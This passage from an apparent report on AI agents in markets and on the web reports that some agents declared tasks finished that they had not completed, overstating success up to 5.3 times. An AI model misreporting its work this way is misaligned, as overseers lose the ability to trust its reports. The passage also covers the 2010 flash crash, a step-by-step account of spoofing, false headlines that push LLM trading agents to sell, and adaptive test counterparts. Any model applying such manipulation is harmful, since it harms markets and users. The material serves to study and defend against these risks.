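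Companies can still be responsible for knowing what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Their experiment suggests a basic check before release, in which a company runs its pricing agent against copies of itself and other algorithms, with several versions of the instructions, to see whether prices stay above the competitive level.

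## Trading algorithms and AI trading agents

In a financial market, every order can move the price that all other traders see, and much of the trading software reacts to that price within milliseconds. A loop like the one between the two book-pricing programs can therefore cause damage within minutes. The best-documented example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged without any news to explain it and recovered almost as fast. Language models have since started to trade, and a 2026 study examines whether they could cause a similar crash.

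### The crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $55,000. That September, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its account at length in *The Flash Crash*.

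Prices had been falling all day amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells many times a minute, bought some of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought some of these futures and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

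Between 2:41 and 2:44, the E-mini dropped about 3%, and high-frequency traders then began quickly passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they accounted for about 49% of all trading, over 27,000 contracts, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to staff report figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A second later, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

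At that point the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. But many individual shares kept falling, partly because the drop had triggered small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Shortly after 3 p.m., most prices had returned to normal.

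### How resale sped up the selling

The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. But when fast traders pass a contract among themselves, each trade adds to the volume, even if no new buyer has arrived. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the program responded to the rise in volume by sending more sell orders to the market.

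Suppose other business in the market amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the program's own sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, the total volume is 10,000 + ms, so in the next minute it sells

s′ = 0.09 × (10,000 + ms) = 900 + 0.09m × s

The outcome depends on the coefficient of s, as it did for the buying services that retrained on their own effects. Here that coefficient is 0.09m.

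| Contracts the program sells | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| Minute 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| Minute 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |
| Minute 10 | 989 | 1,636 | 13,038 |
| Minutes needed to sell 75,000 | 76 | 47 | 11 |

Once m exceeds about 11, the factor is above 1 and the program sells more each minute until it runs out of contracts. Below that level, sales level off, but even moderate resale makes the sale much shorter.

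The real figures show how misleading volume was. If 27,000 contracts were 49% of the trading, about 55,000 changed hands in those 14 seconds. At 9%, that volume would have let the program sell nearly 5,000 more contracts over the next minute. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000, an average of 2,700 a minute. A rule that also looked at the price, or a cap on sales per minute, would have weakened the loop.

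### The dispute over causes

The staff report blamed the large sale, the way the program carried it out and a market already under stress. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed this up as "no one culprit". Much of the later argument is about how much the high-frequency traders contributed.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They classified the 16 most active intermediary accounts as high-frequency traders. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The second-by-second relationship between their purchases and the price was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, but for the slower market makers it changed. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about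 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further as they sold.

In the 2010 version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues were more critical of high-frequency traders than in their 2014 revision. They concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. When a price is about to move, the traders' software buys or sells the last few contracts available at the old price, which makes the price move slightly sooner. This makes little difference on a calm day, but when most of the market is selling, it adds to the fall and makes it riskier for slower traders to keep buying. The two versions are compatible, because a trading rule that is harmless in a calm market can do harm in a falling one without changing.

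Later reconstructions disagree about how the selling program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute at once, so other traders must have initiated its trades. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's records, found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price.

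Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the full order book, the list of all orders waiting to trade, millisecond by millisecond. They found the data consistent with the staff report's explanation, but also found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had started to arrive late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, or the delay may just have been a result of heavy trading. If the delay did drive traders away, less of the recovery was due to the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

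### Spoofing and the case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded alone from London, with manipulating the E-mini. CFTC (2015) alleged that his software had put nearly $200 million of pressure on the price for over two hours just before the crash.

Sarao's method, called *spoofing*, is to place orders that will make other traders react, while intending to cancel them. It exploits trading programs that use the order book to predict prices. When sell orders far outnumber buy orders, many of these programs predict that the price will fall and trade accordingly.

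Suppose the order book shows 1,000 contracts on each side. A trader who has just sold 100 contracts adds offers to sell another 2,000 at slightly higher prices. Other traders' software now detects three times as many contracts for sale as buyers want, so it sells too. The price drops by one tick, the smallest possible step, which is worth $12.50 per E-mini contract. The trader buys 100 contracts back, gains $1,250 and cancels the 2,000 offers, which were a fake signal to the other software.

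A spoofer has to keep false orders visible without anyone accepting them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes two of Sarao's programs. One placed four to six very large sell orders, starting at least three or four ticks above the best offer. When the price moved, it shifted them all within about half a second. Of 19,888 such orders over several years, only 90 traded even in part. The other program exploited the exchange's rule that the first order in line at a given price trades first. Whenever someone joined the line behind a false order, the program added one contract to that order, which sent it to the back.

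CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on the day of the Flash Crash, Sarao's layered orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book, and his software changed them more than 81,000 times. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* puts his net profit that day at about $879,000. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

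Sarao also admitted in a settlement that he contributed to the extreme imbalance in the order book, so no trial tested whether the imbalance caused the crash. The timing makes that doubtful, because he cancelled the layered orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues, writing before the plea, judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. In their data, imbalances among orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship with later prices.

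The size of the effect also suggests that Sarao was guilty of spoofing without having caused the crash. According to the court's order, the price fell by slightly more than one tick on average while the layering program was running. A tick was about 0.025% of the price, and the E-mini fell 5.1%, or roughly 200 ticks, between 2:32 and the pause. A trader who uses a one-tick effect thousands of times can make a large profit, but the effect is tiny compared with the crash. The one-tick estimate may also be too high, since Sarao chose when to run the program. However, Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some traders' software was watching the deeper orders and left the market because of them.

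### How language models react to false news

The programs in 2010 reacted to prices, volumes and orders, but an AI trading agent may also read and interpret the news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how three language models trade after reading a false report. Each model managed 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. In the main test, some of its market updates included an unsourced claim that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers also replayed four hoaxes from real markets.

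| Share of decisions to sell | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake press release about Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from a hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

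When models sold in the main test, they sold all or nearly all of their shares at once. Luna usually kept its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports and replied that the reports needed confirmation, so caution is possible. But it still sold in most cases after the invented headline.

The researchers changed "Barack Obama" in the Associated Press tweet to "the President". When the tweet kept Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions and recognised the hoax in most of the others. It had apparently memorised the event, which wouldn't help against a new hoax.

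Without a headline, the models behaved very differently. Luna never traded on price changes alone. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares. DeepSeek tended to sell after large falls when its position was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases after a 6% drop.

Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven code releases enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. One paper described a risk-control agent and a stop-loss, but its code contained neither. Developers who build on these designs would have to add such limits themselves. None of the released code can place real orders, and a firm that connected a design to a brokerage account could add the limits first, so the review doesn't show whether live products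 lack them.

### Crashes in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena simulated a market to find out what happens when many such agents own the same stock. A share is always worth $100, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, based on the choices measured from one of the three models. The four-minute interval comes from TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, which takes at least that long per decision. Wang and Saxena count any fall of 5% or more as a flash crash.

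The invented headline alone lowers the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and all runs with 300 or more. With 400 agents, every run crashed regardless of which model the agents followed, and the price fell by nearly 10% on average.

The speed of the sales matters more than the number of shares. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. It sold 200 shares a second, and the value traders will buy shares at that rate once the price is $2.50 too low. The 400 agents also own 120,000 shares, but sell most of them within four minutes. Selling at an even rate over that time should lower the price by about 6%. The rest of the fall probably occurs because some agents happen to sell their whole positions at the same time, and each order moves the price further when the market is already volatile. Two of the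 paper's checks with 200 DeepSeek agents fit this explanation. The crashes disappeared when volatility no longer increased the effect of each order, and also when each agent split its sale into four parts.

Agents can also make a crash worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a large outside sale that lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall grew to 17.3% because the agents sold when the drop put their positions at a loss. It grew to 10.8% with Gemini agents and did not grow with Luna agents. However, the Luna result depended on the agents' instructions. When the researchers gave the agents five different investor personalities, the momentum traders among the Luna agents sold as the price fell and deepened the fall to 12.7%.

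The simulated market is simple, and some results depend on its settings. Real agents decide at different intervals. When each agent's interval was set between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. Deeper markets also take more agents to crash, and one five times as deep needed 1,500 to crash in every run. The simulation may be too optimistic, because its value traders keep buying however far the price falls, whereas in 2010 the buy orders almost ran out.

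### Halts, loss limits and the exchange pause

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the language model. An automatic halt freezes all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. A hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Source checking lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. Wang and Saxena also simulated Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that US exchanges introduced after 2010. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

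| Control | Fake headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Source checking | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and loss limit | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The exchange's rules keep the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. For example, if a share trading at $100 drops steadily to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without reaching the limit.

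The pause that stopped the E-mini's fall in 2010 used a much narrower limit of 6 index points, or about 0.5%. The automatic halt in the simulation was stricter still. The simulated price normally moves by about a cent a second, and a fall of roughly 20 cents within a minute was enough to trigger the halt. This sensitivity is why the halt worked so well, but it also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, the halt stopped trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A good threshold would be harder to choose for a real stock, because its price is noisier and its value changes.

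The hard loss limit worked in the outside crash because it stopped the agents before they could sell into the fall. It was less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, which made them sell too. Small investors' stop-loss orders had a similar effect on individual shares in 2010.

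A halt stops investors from selling while the price is falling, which could cost them money if the bad news is true. It didn't cost them money in the simulation. When the true value of the share dropped by 8%, agents with no halt or loss limit pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the halt and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

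### When agreement between agents helps

Agents that react alike can also make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders ordered at random. The others were all copies of one language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model) and saw an estimate of the true value in every round. The price stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of language models rose. When all the traders were language models, the price was off by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

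The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the price error rose to between five and seven times its baseline, making the market less accurate than one of random traders would have been. The share of orders that moved the price toward the true value fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%.

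More agents can't average out a mistake that they share. Take the part of each agent's trade that the gap between price and value does not explain. If it has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. For the seven models that Ross and colleagues compared, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging over 100 agents would therefore only halve the variance, whereas it would reduce the variance to a hundredth if the agents were independent.

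Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more strongly correlated trades, and that sharing a developer made no significant difference. The evidence is limited because seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The correlated part of a trade also includes sensible reactions to market trends and analysts' views that all the models saw, so it is not necessarily a mistake. Wang and Saxena's market crashed after the headline about as often with a mix of the three models as with DeepSeek alone.

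The agents in Ross and colleagues' market knew roughly what the share was worth, so they traded less as the price approached that value. Wang and Saxena's agents had no such estimate and sold everything at once, so the price fell too far even when the news was true. Correlated agents thus make prices more accurate when they share a good estimate of value and trade in proportion to the gap between that estimate and the price. They do harm when the estimate is wrong, when they react to falling prices instead of value, or when their orders arrive faster than other traders can absorb them.

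### How much AI trading there is

Ordinary investors can already use AI agents to trade. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. The 1,500 agents that crashed the deeper simulated market would be about 1% of that number, but to cause a similar crash, they would all have to own the same stock and react to the same headline. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how much money the agents manage or how often they trade.

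In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found 80 studies that tested trading agents on historical data, in simulations or in live markets. Only 47 of them explicitly included transaction costs, so some of the reported profits may not be achievable in real trading.

### What regulators have done

After the 2010 crash, Chilton recommended short trading pauses, as did Kirilenko and colleagues. Existing rules also require some controls outside the trading software. Wang and Saxena point to an SEC rule that makes brokers block orders above preset credit or capital limits. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These rules apply whether or not a language model chose the order. But a credit limit would probably not have prevented the simulated crashes, because an agent that sells shares its owner already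 holds needs no credit.

Responses to AI agents in 2026 have so far mostly been warnings and questions. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned mid-year that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents at brokers. Neither action requires anyone to add a control. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks had no way to shut down their AI models in an emergency or no procedure for reporting failures.

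### How far the comparison with websites goes

A false claim on the product page for a pair of headphones could mislead many copies of a shopping agent at once, just as the headline misled the trading agents. The agents might buy out the stock within minutes, but the wider effects would build up more slowly because a ranker takes time to update on the sales, and staff may notice the problem first. In the simulated market, the harm was over before a person could have reviewed the trades.

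Traders in a stock also share one price. When a sale lowers that price, everyone else's shares lose value, which gives other agents a reason to sell. Most online purchases don't affect other buyers this way. A shopper who overpays for headphones doesn't reduce the value of anyone else's pair. Buying scarce items, such as the restaurant tables that agents booked twice, does affect others, but only those who want the same item.

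Mistakes are also easier to undo in shopping than in trading. A buyer can usually cancel an order or return the headphones, and payment systems check for fraud and set spending limits. A completed trade normally stands, although exchanges cancelled some of the trades made during the 2010 crash. Wang and Saxena compared seven fields on six features, including speed, irreversibility and dependence on other participants, and rated only trading high on all six. A shopping agent is therefore less likely to need a halt that works within seconds, but a spending limit outside the model would be useful because, like a trader's loss limit, it still works when the page has deceived the model.

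## Testing agents and detecting change after release

A spending limit caps the damage from bad purchases, but the developer still has to find out when the agent starts making them. Testing before release is of limited help because shops keep changing afterwards, some of them in response to the agent.

### Frozen, live and controlled tests

A developer can test a web agent on frozen copies of websites, on the live web, or on working sites that the tester controls and changes on purpose.

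Mind2Web, a widely used benchmark from 2023, tests agents on saved web pages. It scores an agent by comparing its clicks with those of a person who did the same task. Every agent sees the same pages, so differences in score come from the agents. But Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that an agent can't explore pages that nobody saved and has to follow the recorded route.

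Agents' rankings on saved pages may not hold on live ones. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, ran the same 40 tasks on saved pages and on live sites. On the saved pages, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, got 44% of steps right and GPT-4 got 28%. On the live sites a year later, GPT-4 completed 41% of the necessary steps and MindAct 26%. The live test accepted any route that included those steps, so part of the reversal may come from the scoring rather than from changes to the sites.

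Live tests include real pop-ups, stock levels and website experiments, but their tasks expire. Pan and colleagues checked 780 Mind2Web tasks, none tied to particular dates, about a year after the benchmark's release and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked on the live sites. In 2025 Xue and colleagues found that 47% of 650 tasks were invalid or had an outdated recorded route. At a steady 12% a year, only about 23% would have expired after two years. But the 47% also includes tasks that an agent could still complete by a new route, and the sample came from the full dataset, including tasks with dates.

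Keeping a live test usable takes regular work. Pan and colleagues repaired 18 of their 542 remaining tasks in three months, a pace of about 13% a year.

An agent's answers can go out of date even when its ability to do the task has not declined. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, gave agents 77 everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking, and checked each claim in the answers against the web page the agent had cited. When they judged the same answers again, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. The agents had not run again, so the drop came from changes to the web. Three agents that did the tasks again after 30 days showed no systematic decline.

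Tests on live websites can also leave out the hardest sites. Xue and colleagues excluded websites with strong bot protection, so their results don't show how agents perform on sites that try to block them. If an agent's score on live sites drops from 60% to 50% between spring and autumn, the cause could be a redesign, expired tasks, an A/B test or a new block on agents.

Controlled sites let testers separate these causes, but they are less realistic. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, note that such sites usually lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the real web. In their system, language models build test sites that include these nuisances. Of 1,260 tasks the system generated, 934 passed an automatic check that an agent could solve them.

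| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copies | Which agent does better on identical pages | Whether the agent copes with pages that have changed |
| Live sites | How well the agent works on the web today | Why its score changed |
| Controlled sites | What one particular change does to the agent | How often real sites make that change |

### What deliberate changes do to agents

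Five recent benchmarks keep the task the same and change the site. They use different measures, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeWarp | Old page design to a modern one | Qwen-3 4B, trained on the old design | 23% | 10% |
| SkillShift-Bench | Newer version of the same site | Agents that reuse learned routines (the ASI method) | 54% | 42% |
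| WAREX | Network errors | GPT-4o on WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| StressWeb | Single clicks become double clicks | Average of eight models | 54% | 26% |
| WebPageBench | One control, such as a calendar | 24 pairs of model and agent software | Not published | Not published |

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, with the same content and 231 goals in every design. Agents that worked from page text had fairly steady scores across the designs. For example, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored 20% to 28% when it read the page's code, but 3% to 21% when it worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements.

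Training an agent on one design could make it worse on others. Training Qwen-3 4B on the oldest design raised its score there only from 22% to 23% and cut its score on a modern design from 19% to 10%. Training it on five designs raised its scores on all five to between 30% and 32%, and it scored 30% on a sixth it had never seen. A model trained on the sixth design and then on the oldest got worse on the sixth. Retraining an agent only on a shop's latest layout could therefore make it worse on layouts that other visitors still get. These were small open models with low initial scores, so the effects may differ in size for stronger agents.

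*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) had agents learn routines on one version of a site and then do equivalent tasks on another version. Success fell from 54% to 42%, but failing routines explain little of the drop, because the agents called a routine only about ten times per 100 tasks on the new version, and roughly one of those ten calls failed. The agents may have found the new version harder in general, or missed chances to use what they had learned. Pop-ups that blocked the page reduced success more, to 24% on the familiar version and 16% on the new one.

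*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) placed a program between the agent and the sites, without changing the sites themselves. The program delayed some pages and replaced them with an error message, as a bad connection would. A person would reload the page, but the agents often declared the task impossible. On WebArena, a set of self-hosted practice sites, the average number of steps per task fell from 12.6 to 3.2.

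The researchers then added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. Success on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live sites, had dropped from 42% to 2%, and the instruction brought it back to 41%. The instruction recovered about two-fifths of the loss on WebArena and none of it on a third benchmark, REAL. Each benchmark used different agent software around the same model, so a fix that works in one agent needs to be retested in another.

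*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built sites and measured the share of checkpoints they passed under six alterations. Distorted layouts and cluttered page code lowered the average from about 54% to between 46% and 50%. The average was 46% when each action had a 35% chance of failing, and 43% with pop-ups. The largest drop, to 26%, came when buttons that normally need one click needed two. Even with a notice on the page explaining the new rule, agents passed only 31%. Computer science students completed every task in every condition.

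Few real shops require a double click, so the 26% figure is a poor forecast of a redesign's effect. Still, the test exposed a weakness that milder tests miss: agents kept repeating an action that had no effect, and a notice in plain view helped only a little.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, have the cleanest design. They wrote 65 tasks for six mock sites in Russian and made 87 variants of them, 82 of which change exactly one thing. For instance, an agent has to enter the same train date in a pop-up calendar in one version and in a plain date field in the other. The measure of sensitivity is

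Δ = success on the original tasks − success on their variants

and because the request and the conditions for success are identical, Δ reflects the control and not the task. However, the published results combine originals and variants, so nobody can yet read from them how much a different calendar matters.

### A test in which the site responds

The designers chose these changes in advance, so none of them depends on what the agent does. An agent that always clicks the first product gets the same pages as one that compares all forty. Such tests therefore leave out endogenous non-stationarity, in which others adapt to the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes environments that evolve along with the agent, but mainly as a way to set harder tasks as the agent improves, whereas sellers have no interest in teaching the agent.

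A test of this kind needs a counterpart, a program that plays the shop and learns from the agent's behaviour. For the headphone shop it could work like this:

1. Fix the agent, including its model version, instructions and software, and measure its success on the original shop.
2. Give the counterpart a goal, such as profit, and a list of things it may change, such as product order, descriptions and layout.
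3. Let it learn for several rounds. In each round it tries some versions of the shop, observes what the agent buys and keeps the most profitable version.
4. Freeze the counterpart and measure the agent again on new tasks. The drop in success is the loss from adaptation.
5. Retrain the agent, measure it against the frozen counterpart, then let the counterpart learn again and repeat.

Parts of this procedure exist in other fields. In *OpenART* (2026), a security test, an attacker remembers what worked and changes what the agent sees between rounds. The task and the scoring stay fixed, so a rise in the attacker's success rate can't come from an easier task or looser scoring. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) studies agents that bid against one another. It holds the opponents fixed while testing whether a revised agent is better, so that a change in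 the opponents isn't mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| Stage | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| Original shop | 80% |
| Equally many random changes | 76% |
| After the counterpart learns | 60% |
| Retrained agent, same counterpart | 74% |
| After the counterpart learns again | 66% |

The random changes serve as a control and account for 4 points of the 20-point loss, which leaves 16 for the counterpart's learning. Publishing the 74% figure would be misleading because it measures the retrained agent against a shop that no longer adapts. In learning theory, policy regret corrects the same error. The 66% figure is a fairer estimate, but later rounds could raise or lower it, so the tester should report every round, not only the last.

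The loss also depends on the counterpart's budget. Suppose 2% of the versions it could try exploit some weakness in the agent. If it tries ten versions at random, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With 100 versions it is 87%. An agent that looks robust after ten versions may therefore have a weakness that a longer search would find. A useful report gives the loss at several budgets, along with how many versions the counterpart tried, how many visits it had for each and what it could observe. A counterpart that reads the agent's written reasoning can learn much faster than one that sees only sales.

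Giving the counterpart more visits does not always make a test more realistic. Retailers still struggle to connect agents' visits to purchases, so a counterpart with 10,000 visits and perfect records would be far better informed than most sellers are today. A test against it would give a result closer to a worst case.

Using new tasks in step 4 keeps the tester from mistaking chance for a real loss. Suppose the counterpart tries 20 versions on 50 tasks each, and none of them affects the agent, whose true success rate is always 80%. By chance alone, the worst of the 20 results will be around 70%. A tester who reported that result would be claiming a 10-point loss when the agent's true success rate hadn't changed.

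If a counterpart learned against agent A, its pages target A's habits, and using them to compare A with agent B will make B look more robust than it is. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which tests agents' security, notes that a released set of attacks gives every agent the same inputs, while a test with an attacker that learns as it runs measures what that attacker can discover about a particular agent. For a fair comparison, each agent should face a counterpart that learns against it, and all counterparts should have the same budget.

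The tester should also record the user's costs and the shop's profit. If the shop earns more because it made the delivery date easier to find, the agent's success may also rise, which would make the loss from adaptation negative.

### Detecting a change after release

Even a good test covers only the counterparts that the tester thought of. After release, the developer can watch the stream of finished tasks for a rise in failures. A simple method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps one number, S, which starts at 0 and changes after every task:

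S = max(0, S + x − m − k)

Here x is 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded, m is the normal failure rate, and k is an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. When S reaches a threshold h, the method raises an alarm.

Suppose the shopping agent normally fails 5% of the time, so m is 0.05, and the developer sets k to 0.05 and h to 3. A failure then adds 0.90 to S and a success subtracts 0.10, though S never goes below 0. At the normal failure rate, S loses 0.05 per task on average, so it stays near 0. If a redesign raises the failure rate to 25%, S gains an average of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 per task and reaches 3 after about 3/0.15 = 20 tasks. If every fourth task fails, S is 0.9 after the fourth task and rises by 0.6 every four tasks after that, so it reaches 3.3 at the twentieth task and sets off the alarm.

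The threshold involves a trade-off between speed and false alarms. If tasks fail independently of one another, the average waits are roughly as follows.

| True failure rate | Tasks until alarm, h = 3 | Tasks until alarm, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 1,300 | 21,000 |
| 8% | 240 | 940 |
| 10% | 120 | 310 |
| 25% | 20 | 33 |

With h at 3, a company whose agents complete 1,300 tasks a day would get about one false alarm daily. Raising h to 5 makes false alarms 16 times rarer and delays the detection of a serious problem by only 13 tasks. Real failures come in clusters, because one broken checkout affects every agent that visits the shop. A developer should therefore set h from past records rather than from this table alone.

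### What the alarm misses

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The shop may have changed its layout, a seller may have learned to exploit the agent, or the company that supplies the model may have updated it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash during the ACES experiments. Keeping a separate S for each shop and each agent version narrows down the possible causes.

Saved copies of a site's pages can also help testers judge whether a new failure comes from the site or the agent. If the current agent still succeeds on last month's copies but fails on the live site, the site is the likelier cause. If it now fails on the copies as well, something in the agent has probably changed. This comparison wouldn't show whether the site changed because of the agent.

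The alarm can miss slow changes entirely. Suppose the failure rate rises by one point a month and the developer resets m every month to the latest rate. The gap between the true rate and m never exceeds one point, well below the allowance of five, so S does not tend to rise. After two years the agent would fail 29% of the time, and the monitor would still classify that rate as normal. Keeping the original m as a second baseline prevents this, but it causes more alarms over changes the developer already knows about.

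The most serious gap is that a failure goes uncounted unless someone records it as one. On WebPageBench, GPT-5.6 Luna running in the OpenManus software declared all 152 tasks finished but had completed only 59%, according to the sites' own logs. The same model in OpenHands declared 64% finished and completed 63%, so the reliability of such reports depends heavily on the software around the model. Changes to the site can also make the reports less reliable. In StressWeb, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved when clicks worked differently.

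If the agent's true failure rate rises from 5% to 25% but it reports four-fifths of its failures as successes, the recorded rate stays at 5% and S stays near 0. Monitoring therefore requires evidence from outside the agent, such as the shop's order confirmation, the price charged to the card or a person's check of a random sample. Checking one task in ten would still detect the rise to 25%, but after about 200 tasks instead of 20.

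Developers can monitor some warning signs without judging whether the agent succeeded. Kara and colleagues suggest that a sudden drop in steps, time and cost per task can indicate a technical failure, since all three fall when an agent gives up early. A developer can apply CUSUM to the number of steps as well as to failures.

If sellers learn which claims the agent trusts, the agent may still buy suitable headphones on time but pay $12 more than it would have last month. A count of failures would miss this. A second CUSUM could track the difference between the price the agent paid and the lowest price for a suitable pair, as long as something other than the agent finds the lowest price.
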